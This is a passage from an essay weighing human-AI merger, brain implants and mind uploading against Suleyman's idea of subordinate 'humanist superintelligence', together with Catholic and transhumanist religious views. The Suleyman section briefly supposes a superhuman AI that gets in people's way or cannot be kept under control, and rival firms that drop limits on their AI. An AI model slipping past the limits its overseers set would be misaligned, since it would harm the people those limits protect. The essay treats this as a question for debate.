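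Kurzweil replies by defining humans as beings who expand how they think, and *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, agrees with him. The essay predicts that most devices will stay outside the skull and argues that each person has the right to decide with little interference from the state. It also calls for legal protection, for instance against subpoenas, for data about what goes on in people's minds.

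Letting people choose whether to merge would meet Torres's objection if many declined and could still live well, because humanity as it is would then continue beside enhanced people. But in 2017 Altman wanted merger to put everyone on one team, and it can't do that if it leaves billions of people out. Merger would have to be nearly universal to remove the conflict, and the closer it comes to that, the stronger Torres's objection gets.

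### Suleyman's alternative

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would rather keep AI separate from people and subordinate to them. In a November 2025 essay he called his goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems, such as one for medical diagnosis, that work within limits and only in the service of people. He also denies that AI systems have feelings or wishes, and in a passage quoted by Fortune he wrote that they must remain that way if humanity is to flourish.

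If Suleyman is right, people don't need to merge with AI, because a tool with no aims can't oppose them. But an AI can get in people's way without feeling anything, just as a chess program takes its opponent's queen without wanting anything in the human sense. His plan therefore depends on whether the limits on AI hold, regardless of whether AI is conscious. Musk would object that people can't stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are, and that a company that limits its AI will lose to one that doesn't.

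Both objections also apply to merger. An implant connected to a superhuman AI needs the same limits, and rivals can build systems that leave people out. Suleyman's approach has the advantage of not requiring an interface that nobody has built, but it deals only with control. It does not answer Musk's complaint that people would be useless beside a friendly AI, and a perfectly obedient AI that did all the work might make that problem worse. Whether this justifies brain surgery depends on how much people need to be useful, and pensioners are often happy without useful work to do.

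### The body and the soul

Catholic theology conflicts with the idea of a person on which uploading depends. Thomas Aquinas taught that the soul is the form of the body, so a human being is both together, and he wrote that "my soul is not I". Moravec took nearly the opposite view when he called everything except the pattern "mere jelly". Like Aquinas, *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, treats human intelligence as belonging to a unity of body and soul. On this view, uploading couldn't save anyone, because software would lack the body and engineers couldn't transfer the soul.

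The objection to enhancement is narrower. In *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), the Vatican's International Theological Commission called it "unthinkable" that genetic modification could produce a superhuman with new spiritual faculties, because the soul is not a human product. The same reasoning would apply to implants, but it permits medical treatment and doesn't obviously rule out a faster memory, which is not a spiritual faculty.

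These arguments persuade few people who don't believe in souls, though Schneider and other secular philosophers reach a similar conclusion about uploading without appealing to souls. Believers also disagree with one another. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, connects enhancement with the Mormon teaching that people can become like God, and the Christian Transhumanist Association regards technology as part of the work of renewing creation.
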